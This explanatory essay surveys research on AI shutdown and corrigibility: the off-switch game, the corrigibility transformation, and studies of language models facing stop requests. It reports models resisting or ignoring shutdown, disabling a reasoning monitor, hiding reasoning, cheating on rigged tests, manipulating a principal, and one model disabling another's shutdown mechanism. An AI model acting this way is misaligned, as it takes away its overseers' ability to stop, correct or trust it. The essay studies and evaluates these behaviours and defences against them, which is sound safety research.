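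Ward and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model had intended the user to get help. In another demonstration, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It kept hinting when the user suggested an apple, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana.

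A third demonstration shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. The demonstrations use single conversations, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet the theorem's assumptions.

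A tester could check whether a chatbot is manipulating the stop request by telling it that the user will stay for an hour whatever it says, and seeing whether the flattery stops. This might miss a chatbot that also flatters for ratings. In the example with a bonus of 10, guaranteeing that the user stays would not change the chatbot's behaviour, because the ratings would still outweigh the effort of flattering. The tester would have to guarantee both outcomes together. With ten possible outcomes there are 1,023 combinations to try, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking them all is infeasible in practice.

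The test can also miss habits. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. Similarly, a chatbot whose training rewarded long conversations might go on flattering a user who was certain to stay anyway. By the behavioural test, the chatbot would not intend to keep her there, even though it had learned to flatter because flattery kept people talking.

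The effect test would detect this habit without inspecting the chatbot's internals, if the tester knows when each user would have been better off stopping. Asking users afterwards is unreliable, because a chatbot that can charm them into staying may also keep them from regretting it. A tester could instead ask users beforehand when they want to stop, randomly assign them to a plain or a flattering version, and count how many in each group stay past their own limit. Some will stay because the conversation was better than they expected, so the count would overstate the harm, but a large difference between the groups would be a good reason to investigate further.

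## Obeying because the human may know better: the off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can learn from her request to stop. If she asks it to stop, its plan is probably worse for her than it had supposed, so an agent that works for her benefit has its own reason to stop. The off-switch game relies on this evidence, which causal indifference is designed to discard.

The off-switch game belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in a 2016 paper of that name. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals by watching her act as if she were alone. CIRL makes this a game between a human and a robot. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes it, both players start with the same probabilities for the human's possible reward functions,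 the human then finds out which one is hers, and both act to maximise it. The robot cannot see the function that determines its score, so it has a reason to watch her and learn. She has a reason to teach it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting exactly as she would on her own is not her best strategy.

### One plan and one switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues reduce shutdown to a single decision. A robot has a plan worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

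Suppose the plan is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. A human who never makes mistakes allows the plan only when it is worth +4, so waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is 1.8 more than the robot gets by acting at once.

In general, the gain from waiting for a faultless human is the smaller of two quantities:

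min{ E[U | U>0] × P(U>0), E[−U | U<0] × P(U<0) }.

In the example these are 2.8 and 1.8. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad. But it can be tiny, such as 0.06 when the bad case has a probability of 0.01.

The robot gains from waiting because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning stopped the robot three times in ten regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7, and the robot would do better to protect itself from lightning.

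### How often the human may be wrong

Now let the human make the wrong decision at rate e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 6 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e,

which exceeds 1.0 only if e is below about 0.39. A robot that gives the bad case a probability of 0.01 expects 3.90 from acting at once and 3.96 − 4.02e from waiting, so it waits only if e is below about 0.015. The human may be the same person in both cases. A robot that was happy to wait for someone who errs one time in ten now bypasses her, because it has become more confident in its plan.

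The same thresholds apply to a robot that has already received a stop request and can choose whether to obey it, because waiting and acting at once lead to different results only when she says stop. With e = 0.1, a request raises the probability of the bad case from 0.3 to 0.79, and the robot stops. If the probability starts at 0.01, the request raises it only to about 0.08, and the robot carries on because doing so is still worth about 3.2.

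Needless stops account for most of what the confident robot would lose by waiting. This creates a conflict with vigilance, because someone who stops a CIRL agent whenever she is in doubt also teaches it that her requests are weak evidence that it should stop.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some humans should not have the switch, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. They prove that a robot certain of U should wait only for a faultless human. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

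σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her permission tracks the plan's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overruling happened at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows that she is irrational.

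*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a penalty for consulting the human to the model. If the penalty is large enough, the robot may bypass even a human who never makes mistakes. For example, if asking lowers the robot's utility by 0.1 and it expects to gain only 0.06 from her answer, it won't ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a designer who responds by making the robot very unsure of itself makes it less useful. They find that the robot helps the human most when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Too much uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

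Still, unlike causal indifference, this approach gives the agent a reason to keep its principal well informed. If a briefing cut her error rate from 0.3 to 0.1 in the original example, the value of waiting would rise from 1.42 to 2.34, so the robot would give up as much as 0.92 to brief her.

The robot values her judgement only as a source of information, so it may stop deferring to her if it finds a better source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If she errs 5% of the time, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 2.57. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch and then learn the plan's true value from her records. This would have an expected value of 2.7, after subtracting 0.1 for reading the records, so the robot would disable the switch and decide for itself.

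### Obedience that wears off

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives a long series of orders and uses them to estimate the human's preferences. They prove that the best such robot follows every order if the human always gives the best one, and otherwise sometimes disobeys. In their simulations, the robot's obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the optimal orders.

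That is good for the human if the robot's model of her is right. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot is less obedient than it should be. Suppose a delivery robot is certain that she cares only about saving time and fuel, and she orders it to take a slow, wasteful route that avoids a school. No weighting of time and fuel makes her order the best choice, so the robot will never follow it, however often she repeats it. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now, and give the robot a model with too many features rather than too few.

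They also propose a way to detect features missing from the robot's model. A robot that adopts whichever preferences make the human's orders most probable should almost always follow her first order. If it would refuse that order, its model is probably missing features, and it should defer to her.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a related safeguard can fail. The robot follows orders for a trial period and checks whether its model predicted them. It acts on its own judgement afterwards only if the predictions were correct. Suppose a bug makes the software treat "shut down" and "pause" as the same action and always carry it out as a pause. The robot predicts every order correctly and passes the check. After the trial, it pauses whenever it should shut down.

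### A sign error

Carey's main example is a fault that no stop request can correct. A safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. In one system out of ten, a programming error makes the system calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

The faulty system always takes the risky action, because it values that action at either 2 or 54. Even if the human's plea convinced it that θ = 1, it would only value the action more. The system is faulty and θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders she gives. Adding a shutdown option that the system may decline doesn't change this.

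Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the system to shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe action first and order a shutdown if the system disobeys. The human gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid receiving the shutdown order, it does, and the expected loss returns.

A wrong prior does the same damage as a wrong sign. If a robot in the off-switch game assigns zero probability to the bad case, its error threshold is zero, and no human is reliable enough for it to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem remains true, but it assumes that the robot's prior and reward function are sound, and people want an off switch mainly for systems that have something wrong with them. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system. Designers should be able to verify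 its code, and the system should have no reason to remove it and a slight reason to keep it. He thinks such a system could be described within CIRL. However, its obedience would come from the module rather than from its uncertainty.

### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and keep the human perfectly rational. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code that is meant to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

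| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from its question. With version 1.0 she expects −1 from running it and refuses, and with version 2.0 she expects +2 and agrees. The average over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Even though the user makes no mistakes given what she knows, and the assistant wants exactly what she wants, it bypasses her half the time under the best arrangement.

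If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average value would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can report everything it has observed never needs to bypass a rational human. But smaller improvements in what she knows can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, they let the user see the full version number instead of only its first digit. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant, which had asked about both kinds of code, now asks about only one. In another game, adding a single message that the assistant can send changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

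In all these games, the assistant's disobedience benefits the user by construction. Garber and colleagues are still concerned, because a payoff function may not capture everything that people want. They leave open whether such cases are common in practice. Their result matters most for an agent that knows more than it can explain, because full reporting is the only remedy that always works and such an agent cannot provide it.

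### Listening without deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result about the value of information, which says that an agent can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) disputes both the assumptions of Good's result and the comparison.

Good's agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Designers may prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent can rationally refuse evidence that might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should suspect that it will sometimes update wrongly. Neth argues that this suspicion can also make it rational to refuse free information.

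Neth's other objection applies even to a perfect reasoner. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if she never errs. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%.

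Rob still satisfies Good's assumptions, so he would never prefer to avoid hearing Alice's answer. But at an error rate of 2%, he would book regardless of what she said. Hearing her and then deciding for himself is worth 40, while doing as she says is worth 39.68. Good's theorem gives Rob a reason to listen, but deferring means giving up the option to overrule her.

If Rob's beliefs about Alice are accurate, she benefits on average from being overruled. Neth objects that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but they must now specify a good prior over those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. An agent with a strange prior could make an irreversible change because it felt sure people would like it. In an example Neth takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an agent fixes climate change in a way that permanently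 turns the sky orange.

This is the most damaging objection to CIRL as a safety guarantee, though it doesn't show that a CIRL agent would often disobey. Neth thinks misleading signals are common enough that failures would not be rare, but how often the agent would fail depends on priors that nobody has yet written down.

### Certainty about the principal

Carey and Everitt give conditions under which a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned, meaning that it stops whenever stopping is better for the principal, given her information. Their Proposition 18 requires that:

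1. the agent can tell from its observations exactly what she wants,
2. its choice at D2 determines whether it shuts down,
3. she never asks for a stop when carrying on would be better, and
4. the agent knows everything else that influences her decision.

Conditions 1, 2 and 4 imply that the agent stops whenever stopping is better for the principal. The agent knows everything that bears on her decision and can stop whenever it chooses, so if it carried on when stopping was better for her, it would not be maximising her utility. Condition 3 matters for obedience because it ensures that the agent never has a reason to refuse one of her requests.

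The conditions require far more knowledge than an ordinary assistant could have. Condition 1 is also hard to reconcile with the off-switch game, in which the robot waits because it does *not* know what the human wants. The two are compatible only if the agent's certainty comes from an honest request. If it already knows what she wants from some other source, it learns nothing from her request.

An agent can also be certain and wrong. In Carey and Everitt's Example 26, the principal wants one of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability. If the agent leaves her alone, she asks for the one she wants. If it manipulates her, she asks for the next number up, with 0 following 2. The agent can undo this shift, so it can manipulate her and still do what she wants. In an alternative model of the principal, manipulation shifts her request by two places instead of one. (The paper's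 text describes this second principal as always accurate, but the figure's caption and the policy given as optimal both require a different distortion.)

| Policy | If manipulation shifts her request by one | If it shifts her request by two |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, then undo a shift of one | Over 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Manipulate, then undo a shift of two | −2/3 | Over 2/3 |
| Leave her alone and obey | 2/3 | 2/3 |

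Plain obedience earns the same under both models because it never relies on a theory of how manipulation works.

Carey and Everitt write that a CIRL agent will manipulate her in whichever way suits the model it finds more probable. That seems too strong. Their figures roughly fit payoffs of 1 for the right task, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for stopping (action 0), plus a small bonus for manipulating. With a bonus of 0.04, manipulation beats obedience only if the agent is more than 97% sure of its model, so an agent with reasonable doubts would not manipulate her. The example is about overconfidence, as Carey's sign error was, but here the agent is wrong only about how she behaves, not about what is good for her.

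### Whether an emphatic request would work

Thorstad makes the best case for expecting agents to respond to requests. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. According to Thornley's theorem, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad argues that the theorem describes only what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He adds an earlier step in which a human may request a shutdown, and the agent revises its beliefs before deciding what to do about the button.

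The request could change the agent's decision in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on may end badly, especially if people can show how strongly they feel. Second, an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will distinguish blocking a button nobody has mentioned from blocking one after somebody has asked it to stop.

When the stakes are high, the argument from evidence can justify stopping even if a catastrophe remains unlikely. Suppose carrying on is normally worth 4, but an agent thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that it will cause a catastrophe worth −10,000. Without a request to stop, carrying on is worth about 3. The principal then makes an emphatic request, of a kind she would make 90% of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 1% of the time otherwise. The probability of catastrophe rises only to about 0.9%, but carrying on is now worth about −85, so the agent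 stops. It would stop even if the request were only a little over four times as likely when a catastrophe was coming as when it wasn't.

This result depends on three things about the agent:

- **Its prior.** If it starts with a probability of one in ten million, the same emphatic request leaves carrying on worth about 3.9.
- **Its concern.** If it values the catastrophe at −10 instead of −10,000, carrying on is again worth about 3.9.
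- **Its opinion of the principal.** If she makes emphatic requests 30% of the time when nothing is wrong, carrying on is still worth about 1.

Thorstad grants that his opponents could assume that agents are badly confused about human preferences, or care little about them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. He replies that they would have to defend this assumption, and that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe. But a designer who wants a guarantee has to rule out such agents, and Carey's example shows that a single wrong sign can produce such an agent.

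Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a similar distinction. An agent that is uncertain of its objective prefers to defer, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational enough. If the agent regards its objective as settled, it has a reason to reduce its chance of being overruled, even if that objective is human welfare. For Clark, "settled" also covers the agent's confidence in its own competence, so an agent that knew exactly what its principal wanted but suspected it might make mistakes could still benefit from her veto.

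The principal can affect the third item on the list herself, perhaps without meaning to. If emphatic requests are the ones that work, she has an incentive to make all her requests emphatic, including those that only save her time. Each false alarm makes the next request weaker evidence of danger, and an agent that has learned this may continue when she has a good reason to stop it.

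## The corrigibility transformation and shutdown tests on language models

An agent that obeys because it thinks the principal may know better can stop obeying once it trusts her less. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) presents a method that does not depend on that trust. The method takes whatever goal the agent has, good or bad, and changes how the agent scores its actions so that it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. It treats shutdown as one kind of update to the agent's goal, and covers only updates that people send through channels the designer has chosen.

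### An agent that is free to refuse

Hudson begins by letting the agent refuse any update at no cost. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, an earlier account of the method, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. Every action then comes in two versions, one in which the agent refuses any update that arrives and one in which it accepts. Both versions get the same basic score, which is what the action would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused. Accepting earns a small bonus, δ, on top:

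R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + δ × i.

Here s is the present situation, a is the action, and i is 0 if the agent refuses an update and 1 if it accepts. Q(s, a_0) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects under its original goal if it takes the action, refuses any update and keeps pursuing that goal. The agent picks the version with the highest score and ignores its scores at later steps.

Suppose reaching a target gives a reward of 10. The direct route has a 0.5 chance of a stop request, and a detour to disable the stop signal reduces the reward by 1.

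| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Take the detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Without the option to refuse, the original agent would compare 5 with 9 and disable the signal. Once it can refuse without penalty, the detour to disable the signal is wasted effort. The new scores then remove its reason to refuse, so it goes directly to the target and stops if instructed.

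The agent gets the bonus for being ready to stop, whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. With a bonus of 100, going directly would score 110 and taking the detour 109, so the agent would behave as before. By contrast, a reward for actually stopping had to fall within a narrow range to avoid both kinds of interference.

The score resembles the "carry on" half of causal indifference, but here the agent can actually refuse, so a designer can check its forecasts of what follows a refusal. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* stresses that nobody deceives the agent. It also contrasts the method with asking an agent to suppose that a reliable off-button has failed. Such a failure could happen only in very strange circumstances, and the agent would then have to plan for them.

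### What counts as a corrigible goal

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if being certain to keep it through designated updates, in any set of future situations, would not change the agent's best actions. The original goal in the table fails this test because that certainty would raise the score for going directly and accepting from 5 to 10, which ties for first. The transformed scores already assume a refusal, so the same certainty doesn't change them.

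This definition is about incentives and does not imply obedience, which comes from the bonus. If the designer leaves out the bonus, both versions of the direct route score 10, so the agent could refuse every request even though its goal is still corrigible by the definition.

Hudson's main theorem applies to every goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The transformed version of such a goal is corrigible. It also has an optimal policy that achieves the original goal exactly as well as the original agent would, up to the first update request. The second claim assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal, which Holtman's proof also assumed. Hudson expects that the transformed agent would usually benefit if this assumption failed, since people cooperate more readily with an agent they can correct.

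When the agent is certain to keep its goal through updates, no other corrigible goal serves the original goal better than the transformed one. The transformed goal also lets people stop an action partway through, which many corrigible goals do not.

### When refusing is not free

The method depends on the agent losing no reward when it refuses, and that is partly up to people. Suppose the principal responds to a refusal by cutting the power. Going directly and refusing then scores only 5, so going directly and accepting scores 5.1. If the agent can first talk her out of wanting to stop it, which lowers its score by 1, doing so and accepting scores 9.1. The agent therefore manipulates her, even though it would have accepted her request.

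Taylor's three-sided die had the same problem. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* acknowledges that the agent still has a reason to resist channels nobody has designated, and suggests that this matters less if the agent expects people to try the designated ones first. But the score concerns a case in which people have already tried a designated channel and the agent has refused. The designer would have to let refusals stand, which is hard to promise when people want to stop the agent because it is dangerous.

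Hudson notes in a footnote that the method strictly discourages preventing updates only when doing so lowers the agent's reward. In the example, a detour to disable the stop signal would tie with the direct route at 10.1 if it lost no reward. If the disabled switch also yielded a part worth 0.01, the agent would prefer the detour. Hudson also accepts that an agent may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect, as a chatbot does when it flatters users to get better ratings.

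The corrigibility transformation leaves Carey and Everitt's other two conditions, vigilance and caution, to the original goal. This can fail for caution. In the earlier crane example, lifting a load is worth 10 and setting it down is worth 6. If the crane's goal includes a penalty for stopping with a load in the air, the penalty doesn't affect the score, because the score is calculated as if the crane refuses to stop. The crane therefore lifts the load, accepts the stop and leaves the load hanging. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalise hanging loads whether or not the crane stops.

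The basic formula also gives no credit to a warning that is useful only because it leads to a well-timed stop. Hudson offers a variant that scores each action by whichever is better, refusing or accepting. This would credit the warning, but only if stopping at the right time already has value under the original goal.

The agent must also be indifferent to its later scores. Suppose it expects another 10.1 at the next step if it is still running. Accepting gives it a 0.5 chance of losing that score, so the bonus of 0.1 is too small if the agent gives the next score more than about 2% of the weight it gives the present one. With a larger bonus, the agent could care more about later scores and still accept. Hudson thinks short-sightedness is a reasonable default for a neural network, because long-term goals have to be learned, but does not claim to be certain.

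### Passing the property on

The basic transformation does not stop an agent from launching a helper that ignores stop requests. Hudson's extension first gives the agent the power to refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, directly or through other agents. The score assumes that the agent uses this power, so a helper that accepts updates is worth as much as an equally capable one that does not. The extension then subtracts a penalty for creating any agent that is not corrigible, and this penalty is larger than the whole range of values the original goal could give.

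This penalty falls on the act of creating the helper, so unlike the penalty under causal indifference, it does not shrink if the helper ignores requests only occasionally. But Hudson's theorem assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, and nobody has a comprehensive definition of creating an agent. As a stopgap, Hudson suggests counting actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal as creating such an agent.

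The vetoes also require physical machinery. Updating a created agent requires the consent of all its ancestors that are still active, so one faulty ancestor could block a shutdown.

### Gridworlds and a monitored coding task

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds, simulated grids that an agent crosses square by square. In the first, the path to the target crossed two squares that each sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. Only one of the signals came through a designated channel, and the agent could disable either by pressing a button. Across 64 training runs with both squares active, the transformed agent accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the signal came. None of the other four designs exceeded 9.4%. Agents that could not refuse shutdown usually pressed the button that disabled the designated signal, as the theory predicts.

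In the second gridworld, the agent earned reward for picking any fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it avoid unripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted 95% to 98% of these updates, depending on how much fruit there was, and a standard agent accepted about 5%. Agents that could not refuse updates avoided supervised fruit instead. (The paper's text describes them as avoiding unsupervised fruit, but its tables show the reverse.) A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce.

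The test on language models used only prompts, with no scores or training. Hudson gave three models 64 coding problems each, with tests that no honest solution could pass, and told them to cheat. Another model monitored their reasoning. Hudson warned the three models that they would be shut down before producing any code if the monitor detected an intention to cheat.

| Share of runs in which the models | No way to disable the monitor | Able to disable it | Able to disable it, transformed goal |
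|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to hide their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

These are large drops, but the prompts differed in more than the transformation. The transformed goal was to act as though the model would disable the monitor, but without disabling it, so it included an order not to do what Hudson was measuring. The ordinary goal was to pass the tests without getting caught. The transformed goal left out the part about getting caught, which alone could explain why the models stopped hiding their reasoning. A prompt with the ordinary goal and a plain order to leave the monitor on would have shown how much the transformation adds. Without that comparison, the experiment mostly shows that these models follow such an order. Hudson expects training with the method to be more robust, but has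 not yet tested this on a language model.

The rate of cheating stayed near 90% because the method does not improve the goal. It is meant only to let people correct the agent once they notice what it is doing.

### A shutdown notice during a maths quiz

Other researchers have also found that a sentence in the prompt can change whether a model resists shutdown. In the most comprehensive study Thorstad knows of, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, each model received a notice that the next use of the command would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

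In this first version, the models had a task to finish and a warning that it would be interrupted, but no instruction to allow the shutdown. The test therefore measured whether a model would block a shutdown that did not depend on its choice to obey, as when a principal turns it off directly. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

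*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the models were also consistently more likely to resist shutdown when Schlatter and colleagues moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt. The system prompt holds standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over the user's, so a developer who wanted to strengthen the shutdown instruction would naturally put it there.

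In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team reanalysed the test. They built a close copy of the quiz and used a stricter measure, which counted anything other than immediately triggering the shutdown as a failure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7% of the time without an instruction to allow shutdown, and 84% of the time with one. In the remaining cases, its written reasoning showed it looking for a way to finish the task or save its work.

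Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told the model explicitly that shutdown took priority over all other instructions and that it should keep using the command. Compliance rose to 100% across 1,000 runs and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under both wordings. In a control version, the shutdown request came only after the models had submitted their answers, and all three always complied.

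They concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive does. They did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere, nor did they rule out a mild preference for staying on. The models may also not have treated the threat as real. In a third of the failures without an advance instruction, and in 89% of those with one, Gemini's output questioned whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle.

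A critic in the discussion objected that finishing a task by avoiding shutdown is the behaviour people have worried about, whether or not the model cares about surviving. A designer can forbid particular instances in the prompt but cannot list them all. One of the investigators replied that a goal adopted from a prompt is much less worrying than one the model has in every context, because people can state in the prompt that obeying them takes priority.

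This difference matters for predicting future systems but less for obedience, which depends on whether the agent stops, not on why it would prefer to continue.

### How much the quiz supports

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that the quiz gives much support to the claim that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons. Nothing in the quiz was harmful. It was one study of one task. Most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. And the reanalysis removed the resistance by making the instructions clearer.

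The first reason counts strongly against the claim about catastrophe, but obedience requires complying during harmless work too. The third is true only of the runs in which Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply. Before they added that instruction, three models resisted in most runs. Thorstad also takes the warning about being wiped as evidence that models comply once they know the reason for a request. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the warning to provoke resistance, and the prompt already produced full compliance without it. The warning didn't reduce compliance, but that is not evidence that giving reasons helps.

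Evidence about models' motives is mixed. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. But in separate experiments by Dawn Song's team, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with, and Song said her prompts contained no such emphasis. Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience would not cover this behavior, because S covers only the agent and whatever it has set running.

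### Stop requests in the middle of real work

Thorstad's complaint about relying on a single task has been weaker since 2026, when researchers tested stop requests in more ordinary settings. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had models run a routine server health check and sent an order to halt after the first or second command. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same task.

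Munirathinam also built an interceptor that watched for the order and ended the program's loop without consulting the model. It worked in all 120 trials across six models. On the same task, the models complied voluntarily 23% of the time. Obedience is defined by S, not by the agent's choice at D2, so a device like this can make a system obedient even if the model inside it is not. The device would have to stop any helpers the model had launched, and the model would have to be unable to tamper with it.

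The largest of these tests is ShutdownMod, for which Biyani and colleagues planned 63,000 trials. They took 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks and 50 sessions from recordings of developers working with a coding assistant. They inserted stop requests in six wordings at ten randomly chosen points in each task or session. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a cryptographic signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

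Placing a shutdown request at random is an intervention on H. The request arrives whether or not anything is wrong, so the test includes requests that the principal might never make on her own, as the definition of obedience requires. An agent that obeys only because a request is evidence of danger might obey less often in the test than in deployment, if it could tell that nothing was wrong.

The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the most resistance. The first two columns come from runs in which the agent could check the signature, and the last two from runs in which it could not. For the last column, the researchers hid an unauthorised request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task, so stopping was the wrong response.

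| Model | Resisted, with check | Stopped, with check | Resisted, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 73.9% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 71.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 94.1% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 98.8% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 99.7% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
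| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 93.9% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 resisted almost a quarter of unsigned requests but none of those whose signatures it could check. Much of what looks like disobedience is thus doubt about who is asking, and an agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. However, in the developers' sessions, 1.4% of responses were resistant, and 61% of those came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

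The wording and timing of a request also changed the results, but the effects differed between benchmarks. A warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget caused the most resistance on the other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where some agents took it as a reason to hurry. Resistance there rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of a task to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench 2, resistance peaked in the middle of a task and was lowest at the end.

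The stopping column matters more for obedience than the resisting column. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as resistant only if the agent postponed, refused or tried to do more of the task. Some responses, such as empty or malformed ones, counted as neither resisting nor stopping. Fable 5 never resisted on Terminal-Bench 2, but in 6.1% of trials it did not register a stop. Those trials would be failures under the definition of obedience if the agent kept running.

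A registered stop is only a choice at D2. The researchers blocked the agents' commands but did not check whether any process had ended, so the trials do not measure S and could not show whether a helper kept running.

### What a clean record rules out

A clean record only puts an upper limit on an agent's failure rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is about 3% after 100 independent trials, and about 0.3% after Gemini's 1,000 clean runs in the clarified quiz. To show that an agent disobeys less than once in a million requests, a tester would need about three million clean trials.

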